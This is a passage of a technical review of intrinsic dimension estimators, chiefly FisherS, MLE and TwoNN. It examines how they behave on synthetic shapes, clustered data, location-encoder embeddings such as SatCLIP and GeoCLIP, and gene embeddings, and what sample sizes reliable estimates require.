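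| Gaussian cloud | 20 | 20 | 20 | 19.8 | 17.1 | 16.9 |
| Cube | 24 | 25 | 24 | 22.6 | 18.2 | 17.4 |
| Cube | 70 | 71 | 70 | 68.7 | 38.9 | 39.2 |

The paper gives the mean error over all 17 datasets as 28.8% for FisherS, 43.8% for MLE and 74.9% for TwoNN. These don't match the individual results printed above them, which average 20.8%, 37.5% and 47.1%, but the methods rank in the same order either way.

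Much of FisherS's lead comes from a single dataset, the noisy curve, where its error is 67%, compared with 274% for MLE and 450% for TwoNN. Without the curve, its lead is small, and its mean error is 18%, compared with 22% for TwoNN and 23% for MLE.

Noise distorts the short distances that TwoNN relies on, whereas the second step of FisherS discards low-variance directions that contain only noise. On the curve, FisherS kept 3 of 13 components. On the flat set, it kept 3 components and returned 2.7, while TwoNN returned 4.7, close to the number of coordinates. FisherS discards a noise direction only if its variance is less than a tenth of the leading component's variance.

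FisherS has its clearest advantage over the neighbour methods in high dimensions. For the 70-dimensional cube, it returned 68.7, while both neighbour methods returned about 39. With 2,500 points in 70 dimensions, even the nearest neighbours are far away, and much of the ball around each point lies outside the cube, which lowers the neighbour methods' estimates. DANCo and ESS, which also exploit high-dimensional geometry, did as well as FisherS, returning 71 and 72. However, the cubes and the Gaussian cloud are favourable cases for FisherS because they fill every direction about equally, so after standardising they closely resemble the sphere used to derive the reference formula.

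FisherS did worse on the three curved sets. It returned 5.8 for a true ID of 4, 8.5 for 6 and 17.4 for 12, which is 42% to 45% too high, and TwoNN was much closer on all three. In each case the cut kept exactly twice as many components as the true ID, and the estimate fell between the two numbers. These shapes bend through twice as many linear directions as they have dimensions. Whitening gives all those directions equal weight, and FisherS counts part of the bending as extra dimensions.

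### Data without a manifold

FisherS does not assume, as the neighbour methods do, that the data have a smooth, locally flat shape. It works on any cloud of points, because every cloud has angles and any frequency of small angles corresponds to some dimension. Binnie and colleagues call this independence a key feature of the method. However, the result is only an equivalent dimension. The data separate as easily as points spread uniformly on a sphere of that dimension, but they may not have a shape with that many degrees of freedom.

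Clusters lower the estimate because points in one cluster lie in nearly the same direction. Albergante and colleagues were concerned with clusters too small and unstable for ordinary clustering algorithms to find, which they call "fine-grained lumping". In one of their examples, the points are 2,932 genes, described by their mutations in 945 breast tumours. The cut kept 34 components, but the genes were only about as separable as points on a 7-dimensional sphere. Most genes were easy to separate, and a minority formed small, tight groups inside an otherwise sparse cloud.

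Gorban and colleagues found a similar effect in embeddings. They used FaceNet, a network that represents each face with 128 numbers, to embed 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people. The cut kept 57 components. The efficient dimension was about 16 at $\alpha=0.8$ and 14 at $\alpha=0.9$, and it rose to 27 and 19 when they ignored pairs of photographs of the same person. FaceNet is trained to place photographs of the same person close together, which partly explains the lower values. Near $\alpha=0.99$, the share of inseparable pairs stopped falling because two pairs of identical photographs were filed under different names. The plateau disappeared when this error was removed, so a few duplicates can matter at large $\alpha$.

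Clusters can strongly affect the estimate. If the data form ten tight clusters of equal size with equidistant centres, one pair in ten falls inside a single cluster and has a cosine close to 1, while pairs from different clusters have a cosine of $-1/9$. The inseparability probability is therefore 0.1, and at $\alpha=0.88$ the formula returns 2.4. Yet the centres span nine linear directions, and each cluster could have fifty dimensions inside it, as long as they are small enough for the cut to remove. A hundred such clusters give 5.0 and a thousand give 7.8. If a classifier pulls each class into a tight cluster, FisherS mostly reflects the number of classes.

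Rao and colleagues preferred angles for their global comparisons because angles are less affected by gradual changes in the spacing between points. However, Binnie and colleagues and Albergante and colleagues warn that uneven sampling lowers the estimate when it concentrates points in a few directions.

### The loop in sixteen coordinates

The loop from the first section, which maps an angle $\theta$ to $(\cos k\theta,\sin k\theta)$ for $k=1$ to 8, separates the effect of bending from the effect of dimension. The figures below are calculated directly from the formula, without the noise, and are not published results.

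All sixteen components have the same variance, so the cut keeps every one, and whitening only rescales the loop. Every point is already at the same distance from the centre. The standardised data are therefore the same loop on a unit sphere, and the cosine between two points whose angles differ by $\delta$ is

$$c(\delta)=\frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=1}^{8}\cos k\delta.$$

This exceeds 0.88 only if $|\delta|$ is less than 0.0987 radians, which covers $0.0987/\pi=0.031$ of the loop. The share for a uniform sphere would be 0.059 in three dimensions and 0.024 in four, so the formula returns 3.7, although the true ID is 1.

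| Margin $\alpha$ | Inseparability probability | FisherS estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.060 | 7.3 |
| 0.78 | 0.043 | 4.6 |
| 0.88 | 0.031 | 3.7 |
| 0.98 | 0.013 | 2.8 |

The estimate falls steeply as the margin increases, so the rule for choosing the margin matters. The rule in the code gives a margin of 0.88 and an estimate of 3.7. The rule in the 2019 figure would give 0.78 and 4.6. Even with unlimited data and a margin approaching 1, the estimate would fall only to 2, because the formula assigns a circle the dimension of the plane around it.

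The neighbour methods avoid this error because they compare distances within one neighbourhood, so the total length of the curve cancels. FisherS compares a single count with the whole sphere, so its estimate depends on the curve's total length. A longer and more twisted curve spreads its points over more of the sphere, which leaves fewer within 28 degrees of any point and raises the estimate. With only its first pair of coordinates, the loop would be a flat circle and the estimate would be 2.0. With sixteen pairs instead of eight, the estimate would be 4.5. The true ID is 1 with one, eight or sixteen pairs.

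The FisherS estimate therefore depends on the number of linear directions with at least a tenth of the leading variance, how finely the data wind through those directions, and the local dimension. The local dimension matters because a surface leaves fewer points at small angles than a curve of similar complexity, but its effect can't be isolated from the estimate. The first two properties may matter more than the ID for a linear classifier. The finest waves in the loop allow a single threshold to separate eight arcs from eight others, and they also raise the FisherS estimate. In this sense, a high estimate reflects linear separability more than the number of degrees of freedom.

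### When one component survives

The opposite error occurs when the largest principal component has more than ten times the variance of the next one. The cut then discards every other component, so each point becomes a single number. Dividing that number by its absolute value leaves only its sign, so every point is either $+1$ or $-1$.

In one dimension, two points with the same sign have a cosine of 1 and two with opposite signs have a cosine of $-1$. If the points split evenly between the signs, half of all pairs are inseparable at every margin. The program uses $\alpha=0.88$ in this case, and the formula returns 0.92 instead of 1 because it approximates the inseparable fraction as 0.453 instead of 0.5. Uneven splits can give lower values, such as about 0.58 for a 90 to 10 split, but any split between roughly 45 to 55 and 50 to 50 gives 0.92 to two decimals.

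This value, 0.92, appears three times in the comparison by Rao and colleagues, for one location network and two image networks. The MLE estimates for the same embeddings were 3.4, 10.9 and 9.9. The location network's estimate stayed at 0.92 under all six ways of choosing points on the map. Three different networks are very unlikely to have the same dimension to two decimals, and one dominant component would explain all three values. The program has an option to print the number of components it keeps, which would test this explanation.

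If the explanation is right, 0.92 means only that one axis has much more variance than the rest. It is not evidence about the other 255, 511 or 2,047 coordinates, because FisherS never used them. A larger $C$ would include some of them. A FisherS estimate is hard to interpret without knowing how many components were used to compute it, a number the 2019 benchmark printed beside every result.

### Local versions

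Bac and Zinovyev extended FisherS in two ways to give a dimension estimate for each point. The pointwise version runs the first five steps on the whole dataset, then puts each point's own inseparability probability into the formula instead of the average. The neighbourhood version runs the entire algorithm on each point's nearest neighbours, typically a few hundred, as if they were the whole dataset.

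On ten solid balls with dimensions from 2 to 11, placed in a row with 500 points in each, the pointwise and neighbourhood versions both recovered the dimensions well. The pointwise estimates varied more within a ball, and the neighbourhood estimates were wrong where a neighbourhood included points from two balls. On a rolled-up sheet, neighbourhoods of 100 points included points from the next layer when the sample was small, and the pointwise estimates were usually too low. On images of handwritten digits, the neighbourhood version gave the digit 1 a much lower dimension than the other digits, which makes sense because a 1 has few ways to vary in shape.

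The neighbourhood version corrects most of the error on the loop. Any arc shorter than about a twentieth of the loop is nearly straight, so its bending falls below the cutoff, one component remains, and the estimate is 0.92, which here is close to the true value of 1. At the same margin, the pointwise version gives 3.7 everywhere, because every point has the same surroundings. Bac and Zinovyev suggest reading a large gap between the two versions as a sign of complex structure, in which distant parts of the data lie in similar directions. A single winding curve such as this loop is enough to produce such a gap.

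Running FisherS on neighbourhoods may also explain a result that otherwise looks inconsistent. Rao and colleagues checked several estimators on points from the surface of a globe, which has an ID of 2. They passed the points through spherical harmonics, wave patterns on a sphere that are the two-dimensional counterpart of the sines and cosines in the loop. FisherS returned 2.03, closer than the MLE's 2.19. But on a whole globe in ordinary three-dimensional coordinates, FisherS should return about 3, and many harmonics should push the estimate higher, as they do for the loop. It would return a value near 2 on small, nearly flat patches. If Rao and colleagues ran the check that way, it supports the local use of FisherS but not the global estimates for which they mainly used it.

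## Do different estimators agree on the same embeddings?

Estimators often return different dimensions for the same embeddings, and they can disagree about which of two models has the higher dimension. Rao and colleagues' study of geographic location embeddings is a good test case. They ran several estimators on the same networks and the same points, and those networks take only two coordinates as input, so the true ID is at most 2.

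### Location encoders

A location encoder is a network that turns a longitude and a latitude into an embedding, here of 256 or 512 numbers. A small model that predicts air temperature or population density can then use the embedding instead of the coordinates. Most location encoders have two parts. The first, the positional encoding, is a fixed formula that replaces the coordinates with the heights of many long and short waves at that place. The second is a small neural network that combines these heights, and training adjusts only this network.

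SatCLIP, GeoCLIP and CSP, the three main models in the study, were trained contrastively on places paired with images from those places. Training changes the network's weights until the embedding of a place is close to that of its own image and far from those of other images. The models use different images and different waves.

SatCLIP learned from satellite images of points across the globe. Its design comes from *Geographic Location Encoding with Spherical Harmonics and Sinusoidal Representation Networks* (2023), which combines spherical harmonics with SirenNet, a network built from sine functions. Harmonics of higher degree have shorter wavelengths. An encoder with $L$ degrees, from 0 to $L-1$, has $L^2$ harmonics, or 100 for $L=10$ and 1,600 for $L=40$. Rao and colleagues tested both versions, SatCLIP-L10 and SatCLIP-L40.

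GeoCLIP was trained on photographs from social media. It uses random Fourier features, which are sines and cosines with randomly drawn directions and wavelengths at several scales. *X Marks the Spot* (2026) mapped the embeddings of several encoders over land and found that GeoCLIP's vary over much shorter distances than the others'. CSP uses waves that repeat at regular steps of longitude and latitude. One version, CSP-fMoW, was trained on satellite images, and the other, CSP-iNat, on wildlife photographs.

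### Two estimators, two rankings

Rao and colleagues computed each model's embeddings of 100,000 points on land, then applied FisherS and the MLE (with 20 neighbours) to them. The comparison also included SINR, a location encoder trained on records of where species occur, and TaxaBind's location encoder, which has the same design as GeoCLIP.

| Encoder | Coordinates | FisherS | Rank | MLE | Rank |
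|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SatCLIP-L40 | 256 | 8.08 | 1 | 2.03 | 6 |
| GeoCLIP | 512 | 7.68 | 2 | 11.21 | 1 |
| SatCLIP-L10 | 256 | 5.00 | 3 | 1.96 | 7 |
| TaxaBind | 512 | 3.33 | 4 | 9.44 | 2 |
| SINR | 256 | 3.19 | 5 | 2.19 | 5 |
| CSP-fMoW | 256 | 1.70 | 6 | 5.18 | 3 |
| CSP-iNat | 256 | 0.92 | 7 | 3.37 | 4 |

SatCLIP-L40 has the highest intrinsic dimension according to FisherS and the second lowest according to the MLE. Its estimate is nearly nine times that of CSP-iNat with FisherS, but 40% lower with the MLE. The rank correlation between the two estimators is −0.14, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. If you picked the model with the highest intrinsic dimension, you would choose SatCLIP-L40 with FisherS and GeoCLIP with the MLE.

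The other distance-based estimators give estimates closer to the MLE's than to FisherS's. On SatCLIP-L40, MOM returned 2.39 and TLE 2.32, and on GeoCLIP they returned 13.0 and 11.5. FisherS therefore differs from the neighbour methods as a group, and an average across estimators would mostly reflect how many of each kind it included.

The same two estimators agree better on networks that embed satellite images. Across the thirteen that Rao and colleagues tested, the rank correlation between FisherS and the MLE is 0.66, and both estimators give CROMA and ResNet152 the two highest values. But the MLE's values are still higher for all thirteen, by a factor of between 1.7 and 12. The largest factors belong to two networks for which FisherS returned 0.92, probably because only one component was left after its cut. The rankings may be more alike here because images vary in many ways, so their true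 ID is not limited to 2.

Each estimator gives nearly the same value when the embedding size changes. Rao and colleagues trained versions of SatCLIP-L10 with 64, 128, 256 and 512 coordinates. FisherS returned 4.9 to 5.0 for all four and the MLE 1.96 to 1.97, while the number of principal components needed for 99% of the variance varied between 36 and 84. This stability is an advantage over counting components, but it doesn't help to decide between 5 and 2, since both values are equally repeatable.

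### Where the points lie

A location encoder gives an embedding for any place on Earth, so the researcher has to decide which places to use. Rao and colleagues compared six ways of choosing 50,000 places, and TwoNN's estimate was the most sensitive to the choice.

| Encoder | TwoNN, Fibonacci grid | TwoNN, random points on the globe | FisherS, Fibonacci grid | FisherS, random points on the globe |
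|---|---|---|---|---|
| SatCLIP-L10 | 44.1 | 2.0 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| SatCLIP-L40 | 12.8 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| GeoCLIP | 24.2 | 15.1 | 11.2 | 11.1 |
| CSP-fMoW | 9.4 | 4.5 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| CSP-iNat | 5.1 | 3.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A Fibonacci grid places points along a spiral so that each covers about the same area. TwoNN fails on evenly spaced points, as Mordacq and colleagues showed with a helix. An estimate of 44 means that the second neighbour was typically only about 2% farther away than the first. Because of this failure, SatCLIP-L10 has the highest TwoNN value of the five models on the grid but the lowest on random points, even though the network is the same. SatCLIP-L40 is affected less, perhaps because its shorter waves distort the even spacing.

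FisherS gives nearly the same estimates for grid and random points, as expected of a method that counts pairs over the whole dataset. However, its ranking of GeoCLIP and SatCLIP-L40 depends on which places are sampled, so choosing FisherS is not enough to determine which model ranks first. GeoCLIP scores higher when points are spread over the whole globe (11.1 against 9.9), but SatCLIP-L40 scores higher when points are on land only (8.1 against 7.7) and under the three remaining schemes.

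### How many neighbours

The neighbour methods also depend on $k$, the number of neighbours. Rao and colleagues varied $k$ from 5 to 200 on 100,000 points and described the MLE as not very sensitive to it. This holds for SatCLIP-L10, whose MLE stays between 2.0 and 2.1 on random points over the globe, and roughly for GeoCLIP on land, where the MLE varies between 10 and 15. But with points over the whole globe, GeoCLIP's MLE rises from 11.0 at $k=10$ to 24.4 at $k=200$.

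The largest change is in ESS (expected simplex skewness), which estimates dimension from the shapes of small triangles formed by a point's neighbours, using the fact that two random directions are closer to perpendicular in higher dimensions. For GeoCLIP on the Fibonacci grid, ESS rose from 12 at $k=5$ to 99 at $k=200$, and on land it rose from 12 to 50.

These rises are hard to reconcile with a GeoCLIP dimension of about 11. If the embeddings filled eleven dimensions, increasing the neighbours from 10 to 200 would widen the neighbourhood by only about a third, since $20^{1/11}\approx1.31$, and the estimate should barely move. On the ground, the area containing 200 points is twenty times as large as the area containing 10, and 4.5 times as wide. The estimate changes because the neighbourhood covers much more of a folded surface.

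The mechanism is easier to see in SatCLIP-L40 because its shortest waves are known to be about 1,000 km long. When 100,000 points cover the globe, a point's 10 nearest neighbors lie within about 130 km, where the embedding surface is still nearly flat, and the MLE is 2.07. Its 200 nearest neighbors lie within about 570 km, a circle wider than the shortest waves, and the MLE is 5.1.

The main comparison may also have used different values of $k$ for different estimators. Rao and colleagues report $k=20$ for all the distance-based estimators, but their MOM values match the $k=100$ values in their separate test of $k$. For GeoCLIP on random points over the globe, MOM gives 22.5 in the main comparison. In the separate test, it gives 22.5 at $k=100$ and 13.5 at $k=20$. Part of the apparent gap between MOM and the MLE on these points therefore comes from the difference in $k$.

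### At most two dimensions

All these encoders compute a fixed function of longitude and latitude, so the embeddings form a surface, which may be folded, stretched or squashed. Every step in the network has a limited slope, so the network cannot raise the dimension of its input. The true ID of the embeddings is therefore at most 2, even if the network has 512 outputs.

Rao and colleagues accept this for spherical harmonics followed by untrained layers, where they say the ID should remain 2. They make an exception for encoders that have learned from images, and stress in their conference slides that the IDs of the trained models are still above 2. Training does add information, for example about climate and vegetation. But the weights are constants once training ends, so this information changes the shape of the surface and not its dimension, just as the terrain on a relief map doesn't stop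 its surface from being two-dimensional.

The values above 2 must then measure something else, and the two kinds of estimator go wrong for different reasons. For the MLE, the likely cause is sparse sampling. With 100,000 points on land, there is about one point per 1,500 km², and a point's nearest neighbour is typically about 20 km away. If GeoCLIP's embedding changes a great deal over 20 km, the nearest points are on different folds, and their distances look like those in a higher-dimensional set. This fits the short waves in GeoCLIP's map. It also fits the high MLE of TaxaBind's encoder, 9.4, since the two models share a design but learned from different data. Sampling one small region densely would test this, because the MLE should fall towards 2 as the points get closer together.

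On SatCLIP, whose waves are long compared with the spacing of the points, the MLE gives 1.96 and 2.03, close to the true value of 2. FisherS gives 5.00 and 8.08 for the same embeddings. Schulte and Rügamer found a similar mismatch between the true ID and the usual estimates in neural networks more generally.

### The validation test was local

Rao and colleagues checked their estimators on points from a globe at four stages: the raw longitude and latitude, the spherical harmonics of those coordinates, the harmonics after a random linear network, and the harmonics after a random SirenNet. The true ID is 2 at every stage, and FisherS came closest each time.

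| Stage | FisherS | MLE | TLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw coordinates | 2.02 | 2.11 | 2.04 |
| Spherical harmonics | 2.03 | 2.19 | 2.34 |
| Harmonics and random linear network | 2.03 | 2.19 | 2.34 |
| Harmonics and random SirenNet | 2.04 | 2.20 | 2.37 |

The FisherS values in this table are almost certainly averages of local estimates, whereas those for the trained encoders are global. Rao and colleagues also map the FisherS estimates point by point for the same four stages, and all four values in the table fall within the maps' narrow colour scale of 2.010 to 2.040.

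A global run would have returned at least about 3 for the harmonics, since the three of degree 1 are just the ordinary three-dimensional coordinates of a point on the globe. (The raw coordinates don't settle the matter, because longitude and latitude fill a flat rectangle, for which FisherS should return about 2 either way.)

A local FisherS run gives about 2 almost automatically, because a small patch of any smooth surface is nearly flat. This property is useful, and it held up in a harder test with CSP's type of positional encoding, where the distance-based estimates were far above 2 in some latitude bands but the local FisherS estimates stayed close to 2. Neither test supports the global values of 5 to 10.

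### What FisherS returns before any training

The global FisherS value of spherical harmonics can be calculated by hand, without a network. The following figures come from that calculation, not from an experiment, and are relevant to how Rao and colleagues interpret SatCLIP's FisherS value. They found that it rises with $L$, which they call the spatial resolution, and took the rise as a sign of greater representational capacity, meaning that the embeddings use more independent directions.

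FisherS begins by subtracting the mean, which removes the single wave of degree 0 because it is constant. Over the whole globe, the other $L^2-1$ waves are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so the cut keeps all of them and whitening only rescales them. The squares of the waves add up to the same total at every place, which means that the points already lie on a sphere. The cosine between two embeddings then depends only on the angle $\gamma$ between the two places, seen from the centre of the Earth:

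$$c(\gamma)=\frac{1}{L^2-1}\sum_{l=1}^{L-1}(2l+1)\,P_l(\cos\gamma)\;\approx\;\frac{2J_1(L\gamma)}{L\gamma}.$$

Here $P_l$ is the Legendre polynomial of degree $l$ and $J_1$ is a Bessel function. The approximation on the right starts at 1 when the two places coincide and falls to 0.88, the usual margin, when $L\gamma=1.0$. Two places therefore count as inseparable if they are less than $1/L$ radians apart, which is 637 km for $L=10$ and 159 km for $L=40$.

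The share of the globe within an angle $\gamma$ of a place is about $\gamma^2/4$, so the inseparability probability is

$$\bar p\approx\frac{1}{4L^2}.$$

For $L=10$ this is 0.0025, and the FisherS formula turns it into a dimension of 6.7.

| Degrees $L$ | Waves | Inseparable within | Inseparability probability | FisherS, untrained harmonics (calculated) | FisherS, trained SatCLIP (reported) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
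| 10 | 100 | 637 km | 0.0025 | 6.7 | 5.9 |
| 20 | 400 | 319 km | 0.00063 | 8.4 | – |
| 40 | 1,600 | 159 km | 0.00016 | 10.2 | 9.9 |

The true ID is 2 in every row. The reported values are for points sampled randomly over the whole globe, as the calculation assumes. The harmonics alone account for the size of both values and for most of the rise between them. If anything, the trained encoders have slightly lower values than the harmonics they started from.

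A rougher version of the calculation approximates the land-only values. Land is about 29% of the globe, so when all the points are on land, each has about 3.4 times as many neighbors within a given distance. Multiplying the probabilities by 3.4 gives 5.2 for $L=10$ and 8.6 for $L=40$, close to the 5.00 and 8.08 that Rao and colleagues report. This ignores coastlines and the correlations between waves that appear when the oceans are missing, which would push some waves below the cut.

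Training may still affect the estimate, because a SirenNet sits between the harmonics and the embedding and could in principle change the estimate a lot. *Geographic Location Encoding with Spherical Harmonics and Sinusoidal Representation Networks* describes SirenNet as a kind of learned positional encoding that can produce its own waves. The agreement could therefore be partly a coincidence. Running global FisherS on the raw harmonics and on an untrained SirenNet for each $L$ would be a direct control. It would take little extra work, since Rao and colleagues had already built untrained SirenNets for their local test.

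Their experiment with GeoCLIP is consistent with the calculation. They added random Fourier features with shorter wavelengths, froze the existing ones and fine-tuned the encoder. The FisherS value rose from 7.7 to 75.7. Because they had frozen the existing features, they attribute the increase to the new high-frequency ones. An estimate of 75.7 for a function of two coordinates is very hard to interpret as a number of degrees of freedom, but it makes sense as a sign of how finely the surface folds.

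### What training does change

Other results in the same study are evidence that FisherS also responds to learning. Rao and colleagues trained versions of SatCLIP on images from a single continent, country or region, keeping $L=40$ and everything else fixed. The global FisherS value fell as the training area shrank. It rose when they added radar images and other map layers to the optical training images. The waves did not change in either experiment, so the differences must come from what the network learned.

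The maps in *X Marks the Spot* show a similar change. Over land, the raw harmonics with $L=40$ follow lines of latitude, whereas SatCLIP's network turns them into smooth regions that follow the geography. Local estimates also respond to the training data. GeoCLIP's local MLE is highest in the United States and western Europe, where most of its training photographs come from.

Rao and colleagues note that FisherS gives quite different patterns from the distance-based methods. They propose using FisherS on the frozen embeddings, to measure how much of the space the embeddings use, and TwoNN inside the small model trained for a task. They defend the choice of FisherS partly by its link to task accuracy. For this purpose, FisherS doesn't need to return the true ID, as long as its value tracks something useful.

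FisherS values are hard to compare across model designs. Two SatCLIP models with the same $L$ and different training data differ only in what they learned, so a gap between their FisherS values is informative. A gap between SatCLIP-L10 and SatCLIP-L40 mostly reflects the number of waves the designer chose. A gap between SatCLIP and GeoCLIP combines the effects of wave design, training data and the choice of places, which can't be separated using the FisherS values alone.

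### Agreement over 521 datasets

Seven location encoders are a small and unusual sample. Bac, Mirkes and colleagues (2021), in *scikit-dimension*, used a broader one, running 19 estimators with their default settings on 521 datasets. Most of the datasets came from OpenML, a public repository, and the rest were measurements of gene activity. Seven of the estimators were linear methods based on principal components, such as the participation ratio and Kaiser's rule. The other twelve included FisherS, the MLE, TwoNN, MOM, TLE and ESS.

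Bac and colleagues described each dataset by its 19 estimates, put each estimator's values on a common scale, and ran a principal component analysis. The first component explained 42.6% of the variance, compared with a little over 5% if the estimators had nothing in common and 100% if they agreed perfectly. All 19 methods contributed to it in the same direction and by similar amounts, so it represents a shared ordering of datasets from low-dimensional to high-dimensional. Bac and colleagues concluded that the methods are consistent enough to average, and that an average sorts datasets into low and high dimension more robustly than any one method.

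The second component explained 21.3% of the variance and roughly separated the linear methods from the rest. The correlations between estimators also split the nonlinear methods. MLE, TwoNN, MOM and TLE gave results similar to those of the correlation dimension, an older method that counts pairs of points within a given distance. FisherS and ESS fell into a different group, with other methods that use the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. The location encoders showed the same division between the neighbour methods and FisherS.

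The agreement in this benchmark is weaker than it looks. The common scale removes differences in level, so two estimators could agree perfectly even if one returned 5 and the other 50 for the same data. The datasets also had between 10 and 13,196 columns, and it is much easier to agree on the order of datasets that differ this much than on the order of seven networks that all do a similar job. The average also correlated with the number of columns (0.44), so the methods may agree partly because they all respond to the shape of the table.

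Bac and colleagues also duplicated every column of a few datasets, which adds no information, and found that the estimates from Kaiser's rule and a related linear rule changed substantially. FisherS, the MLE and TwoNN were robust to the duplication. TLE and the nearest-neighbour method MADA returned meaningless results, such as negative numbers, for a considerable share of the datasets. Rao and colleagues used TLE as one of their estimators.

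### Four estimators on gene embeddings

Running several estimators is good practice, but it is only a check if they can disagree. The Scienta Team's *EVA* (2026) is a useful example. EVA is a model of the immune system, and one part of it reads the activity levels of genes in a tissue sample and gives each gene an embedding of 768 numbers at each of 32 layers. The team took up to 50,000 gene embeddings per layer, at several points during training, and computed four measures:

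- TwoNN;
- the participation ratio;
- eigenvalue early enrichment, which is near 0 if the variance is spread evenly over all directions and near 1 if a few directions hold most of it;
- the Fukunaga–Olsen count, the number of eigenvalues larger than a tenth of the largest.

Three of these come from the same eigenvalues of the same covariance matrix, so they will usually move together whatever the local geometry, and their agreement adds little evidence. The Fukunaga–Olsen count also equals the number of components that FisherS keeps at its default setting. The only independent comparison is between TwoNN and the other three as a group.

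The interpretation in *EVA* is based on TwoNN. The estimated ID rose across the network during the first 100,000 training steps, then fell steadily while the model kept improving, reaching about 1 in the last layer by step 500,000. The paper's one linear result for that layer is that a single principal component explains 97.5% of the variance. The Fukunaga–Olsen count must therefore be 1, since no other eigenvalue can reach a tenth of the first, and the participation ratio is at most about 1.05.

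The linear and nonlinear measures appear to agree that the last layer has collapsed to one dimension, but they describe different sets of points. The 97.5% is for the embeddings of whole tissue samples, and the TwoNN value is for the embeddings of individual genes. Even for the same set, the two results would not be redundant. One dominant axis is enough to bring the linear measures down to 1, but not TwoNN. With 50,000 points along one axis, neighbours lie so close together that even a small independent spread in the other directions would dominate the distances between them and raise the estimate. A TwoNN value of 1 therefore requires the points to lie very close to a curve, which is a much stronger condition than having most of their variance along one line.

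## How many samples does a reliable estimate need?

The number of points needed for a reliable estimate grows exponentially with the true dimension. A few hundred points are enough to identify a clean surface as two-dimensional, but a million are too few to estimate the dimension of a 30-dimensional set to within 10% using the usual neighbour methods. Linear measures such as the participation ratio need far fewer points.

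### Why the requirement is exponential

Neighbour methods need each point's neighbours to be close to it compared with the size of the whole set. If $N$ points fill a $d$-dimensional ball of radius 1 evenly, the point nearest the centre is about $N^{-1/d}$ away. Minimum spanning tree methods rely on the same spacing.

| Dimension | Nearest point, 5,000 points | Nearest point, 1,000,000 points | Points needed for a distance of 0.1 |
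|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.014 | 0.001 | 100 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 10 billion |
| 20 | 0.65 | 0.50 | $10^{20}$ |
| 50 | 0.84 | 0.76 | $10^{50}$ |

Counting pairs over the whole sample is more economical, because $N$ points form about $N^2/2$ pairs. The correlation dimension uses this count: it is the slope of the number of pairs within a distance $r$ against $r$, on logarithmic axes. Eckmann and Ruelle (1992), in *Fundamental limitations for estimating dimensions and Lyapunov exponents in dynamical systems*, worked out the largest slope that a sample can support. All the pairs lie within the diameter of the set, so about $\tfrac{1}{2}N^2\rho^d$ of them lie within a fraction $\rho$ of the diameter. The slope means little unless some pairs remain at a small $\rho$, which requires roughly

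$$d<\frac{2\log N}{\log(1/\rho)}.$$

If "small" means a tenth of the diameter, the limit on the estimated dimension is $2\log_{10}N$, which is 6 for 1,000 points and 10 for 100,000. An estimate close to the limit may reflect the size of the sample more than the shape of the data.

Other bounds are stricter. *Intrinsic limits on dimension calculations* (Smith, 1988) accounts for both the edges of the set at large distances and the gaps between points at small ones. A formula in the online encyclopedia MathWorld depends on the accuracy wanted and the range of distances over which the slope must hold. For an error of 5% over a fourfold range, it requires $42^d$ points, or about $10^{16}$ in ten dimensions. *An Amendment to the Fundamental Limits on Dimension Calculations* (Hong and Hong, 1994) gives $\sqrt2\,(5.24)^d$, which is 22 million in ten dimensions, compared with 100,000 under the first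 rule. The bounds differ so much because they are set for different levels of accuracy, but all of them grow exponentially with dimension.

These limits are also not strict for neighbour methods. In the 2019 benchmark, the MLE returned 9.9 for a 10-dimensional sphere from 2,500 points, where Eckmann and Ruelle's rule gives a maximum of 6.8. The neighbours it used were nearly half the sphere's radius away. The estimate was still accurate because a sphere has no edges and the points covered it evenly, but neither is guaranteed for real embeddings.

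### What theory guarantees

In *Minimax Rates for Estimating the Dimension of a Manifold*, Kim, Rinaldo and Wasserman (2016) studied the minimax risk, which is the probability that the best possible estimator picks the wrong dimension on the hardest data allowed. They assumed that the points lie exactly on a manifold that neither bends too sharply nor passes too close to itself. They measured both properties by the reach, the radius of the largest ball that can roll freely over the manifold. The loop in sixteen coordinates has a reach of about 1.9. A manifold with a small reach can look as if it fills more of the space than it does, which makes its dimension harder to identify.

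For $n$ points in an ambient space of $m$ dimensions, they showed that the risk falls at least as fast as roughly $n^{-n/(m-1)}$ and no faster than roughly $n^{-2n}$. Both rates are faster than exponential, which seems to contradict the bounds above. The catch is in the constants. The full upper bound has the form

$$\left(\frac{A}{n^{1/(m-1)}}\right)^n,$$

where $A$ depends on the reach, the ambient dimension and the other assumptions. It guarantees nothing until $n$ exceeds $A^{m-1}$. For an embedding with 512 coordinates and 100,000 points, $n^{1/511}$ is only 1.02, so the bound is empty unless $A$ is smaller than that. The fast rate also depends on the absence of noise. Kim and colleagues contrast it with a slower, merely exponential rate that Koltchinskii obtained in 2000 for data with noise in every direction.

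Block, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation Using Wasserstein Distances*, removed the ambient dimension from the guarantee. Their estimator draws two independent samples of the same size and computes the Wasserstein distance $W$ between them, which is the smallest average distance that the points of one sample must move to coincide with the other. This distance shrinks as $n^{-1/d}$, so comparing it at sizes $n$ and $\alpha n$ gives the dimension:

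$$\hat d=\frac{\log\alpha}{\log W_n-\log W_{\alpha n}}.$$

Block and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the estimate is within a factor of $1+4\gamma$ of the true ID $d$ if the sample is large enough. The sample size they show to be sufficient involves two terms that are exponential in $d$: $\tau^{-d}$, where $\tau$ is the reach, and $(V/\omega_d)^{(d+2)/2\gamma}$, where $V$ is the volume of the manifold and $\omega_d$ that of a unit ball. If $V$ is only twice $\omega_d$, then for $d = 10$ and a factor of 1.4 ($\gamma = 0.1$) the second term is $2^{60}$, or about $10^{18}$. A smaller sample may be enough, but they consider an exponential dependence on $d$ "likely necessary".

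They also tried the method on samples of 32 to 2,048 images of the handwritten digit 7. With Euclidean distances, $\log W$ was not yet linear in $\log n$, so its slope did not give a dimension. The relationship was much closer to linear when they measured distances along the data, through chains of neighbouring images.

### How far neighbour methods fall short

Neighbour methods underestimate intrinsic dimension (ID) when the sample is too small. Schulte and Rügamer tested this with 5,000 points spread uniformly through balls of known dimension, using 20 datasets for each dimension. Both TwoNN and the MLE gave estimates that were too low, and the error grew drastically as the true ID rose. Changing the number of neighbours did not remove it. In a separate test, they held the true ID at 50 and varied the number of coordinates, which made little difference. The error therefore comes from the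 ID rather than the number of coordinates.

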